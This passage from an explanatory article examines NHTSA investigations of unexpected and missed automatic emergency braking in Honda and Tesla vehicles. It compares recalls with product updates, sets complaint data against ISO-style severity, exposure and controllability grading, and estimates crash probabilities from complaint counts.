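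In January 2025, NHTSA opened a second engineering analysis, covering about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles. After removing duplicates, the agency had 475 reports, including three of crashes.

In July 2026, more than two years into the first analysis, Honda announced a software update for 2018 to 2020 Accords and 2017 to 2019 CR-Vs. Blank (2026), the manager of Honda's American recalls, told dealers in a notice titled *Product Update* that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration. American Honda (2026) gave technicians the same explanation in a bulletin also titled *Product Update*.

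A week later, American Honda replaced that bulletin. The new version describes the update as a way to "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how much the car slows down. It covers adaptive cruise control and a system for preventing road departures as well as AEB, and it no longer mentions programming issues.

The wording could matter because a manufacturer that decides its cars have a safety defect has to recall them. A manufacturer that issues a product update does not admit a defect, and owners may be less likely to respond to an update than to a recall. The update also does not end the investigation, since NHTSA can still seek a recall for these cars and for the later models that the update leaves out.

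### Recalls for both kinds of failure

Manufacturers have recalled cars for spurious braking. In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars running a test version of its Full Self-Driving software because a communication error between two chips could cause false collision warnings or make AEB brake unexpectedly. Tesla corrected the error with a software update within days.

Manufacturers have also recalled cars for missed braking. In 2020 Volvo recalled about 121,000 cars in the United States because their AEB might not detect an obstacle and so might not brake. Under the baseline argument, these cars were about as safe as cars without AEB, provided drivers did not rely on it. The recall shows that a silent loss of AEB can count as a safety defect even if engineers have graded it QM.

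The Tesla recall covered far fewer cars than the investigation that ended without a recall. One likely reason is that a communication error is easy to identify as a defect and to fix. When a working camera misidentifies a shadow as an obstacle, it is harder to distinguish a defect from a normal limitation. ISO makes a similar distinction between its two standards, but it should matter less in law because the driver behind faces the same danger in either case.

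### Comparison with severity, exposure and controllability

An investigation is in effect a second way of grading a failure. NHTSA does not use ASILs to decide whether to seek a recall, but its reasons in the Tesla case partly match the three ratings:

| Factor | In a hazard analysis | In the Tesla investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Predicted injuries if a crash happens | No reported crashes or injuries |
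| Exposure | How often the driving situation occurs | No estimate of how often another car was close behind |
| Controllability | Share of people who could avoid harm | Drivers overrode the braking, and following cars kept enough distance |
| How often the failure happens | Left out | Reports fell sharply after 2022 |

If a fault caused the same braking, an assessor could easily give it an ASIL. A driver behind who did nothing would hit the Tesla with a speed difference of up to 32 km/h, which is severity S2 on Sini and Violante's scale. With exposure E4 and controllability C2, the total is 8, which is ASIL B. If controllability is C1 instead, the rating drops to ASIL A.

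NHTSA may still have been right to close the case. An assessor grades a failure before the car goes on sale and has to consider what could happen, whereas NHTSA had more than four years of reports of actual events and could also take account of how rare the reports had become.

However, its approach is weaker for rare and severe outcomes. A motorcyclist who follows one of these cars too closely could die, even if none has yet. An assessor would have to include that possibility from the start.

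### What complaint counts can show

Complaints are useful for finding patterns. In the Tesla case, they involved higher-speed roads, sunshine and shadows, and many came after the change of sensors. An engineer could use these details to look for triggering conditions that the test fleet had missed.

Complaints are much less useful for measuring how often a failure happens, because publicity strongly affects who complains. By 4 May 2022, eleven weeks after the Tesla investigation opened, NHTSA had 758 reports, more than twice as many as at the start, even though Tesla had released both of its software updates by then. NHTSA noted that complaints rose around the time of the 2021 recall, the opening of the investigation and related news stories. The later fall could also be partly because owners had got used to the braking or given up reporting it.

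The number also depends on who collects the reports. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints about the Teslas, while Tesla's records contained 25,731 reports. The total was about 25,900 after NHTSA removed duplicates.

To turn this total into a rate of unexpected braking, we would need to know what share of events drivers report. If the 695,000 cars each travelled 15,000 km a year for four years, they covered about 42 billion km, and drivers filed one report for every 1.6 million km. If drivers reported 1 event in 10, the cars braked unexpectedly once every 160,000 km, and if they reported 1 in 100, once every 16,000 km.

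A system that draws more complaints is not necessarily more dangerous. The Tesla case produced about 37 reports per 1,000 cars and no crashes, while the first Honda case produced about one report per 1,000 vehicles and 47 crashes. The Honda system may have braked harder, but the companies may also have recorded complaints differently.

The share of reports that involve a crash gives some idea of *P*, the probability that a spurious intervention causes a crash. In the Honda case, 47 of 2,876 reports involved a crash, or about 1 in 60. This probably overstates *P*, because people are more likely to report an intervention that causes a crash than one that doesn't. If they reported every crash but only 1 in 20 of the other interventions, *P* would be about 1 in 1,200.

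If none of the 25,900 Tesla reports involved a crash, *P* would be below about 1 in 8,600 with 95 percent confidence, assuming that the events were independent and that owners reported crashes at least as readily as other events. Owners might have reported crashes less readily if the police blamed the driver behind. That driver also has little reason to complain to NHTSA about a defect in someone else's car, and may not know that the car braked by itself.

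Missed braking is even harder to find through complaints. A driver who runs into a stopped car may not realise that AEB should have helped, or may not want to draw attention to their own mistake. A low number of complaints about missed braking is therefore weak evidence that AEB works well.

Data from the cars can fill some of these gaps. According to American Honda's response, NHTSA asked about the circumstances of each incident, including the traffic, road features such as overpasses and construction plates, and any braking events stored in the vehicle. With such records, investigators can check whether AEB braked and what may have triggered it. To judge controllability, they would also need to know how close the vehicle behind was, which a car without a rear-facing sensor cannot record.
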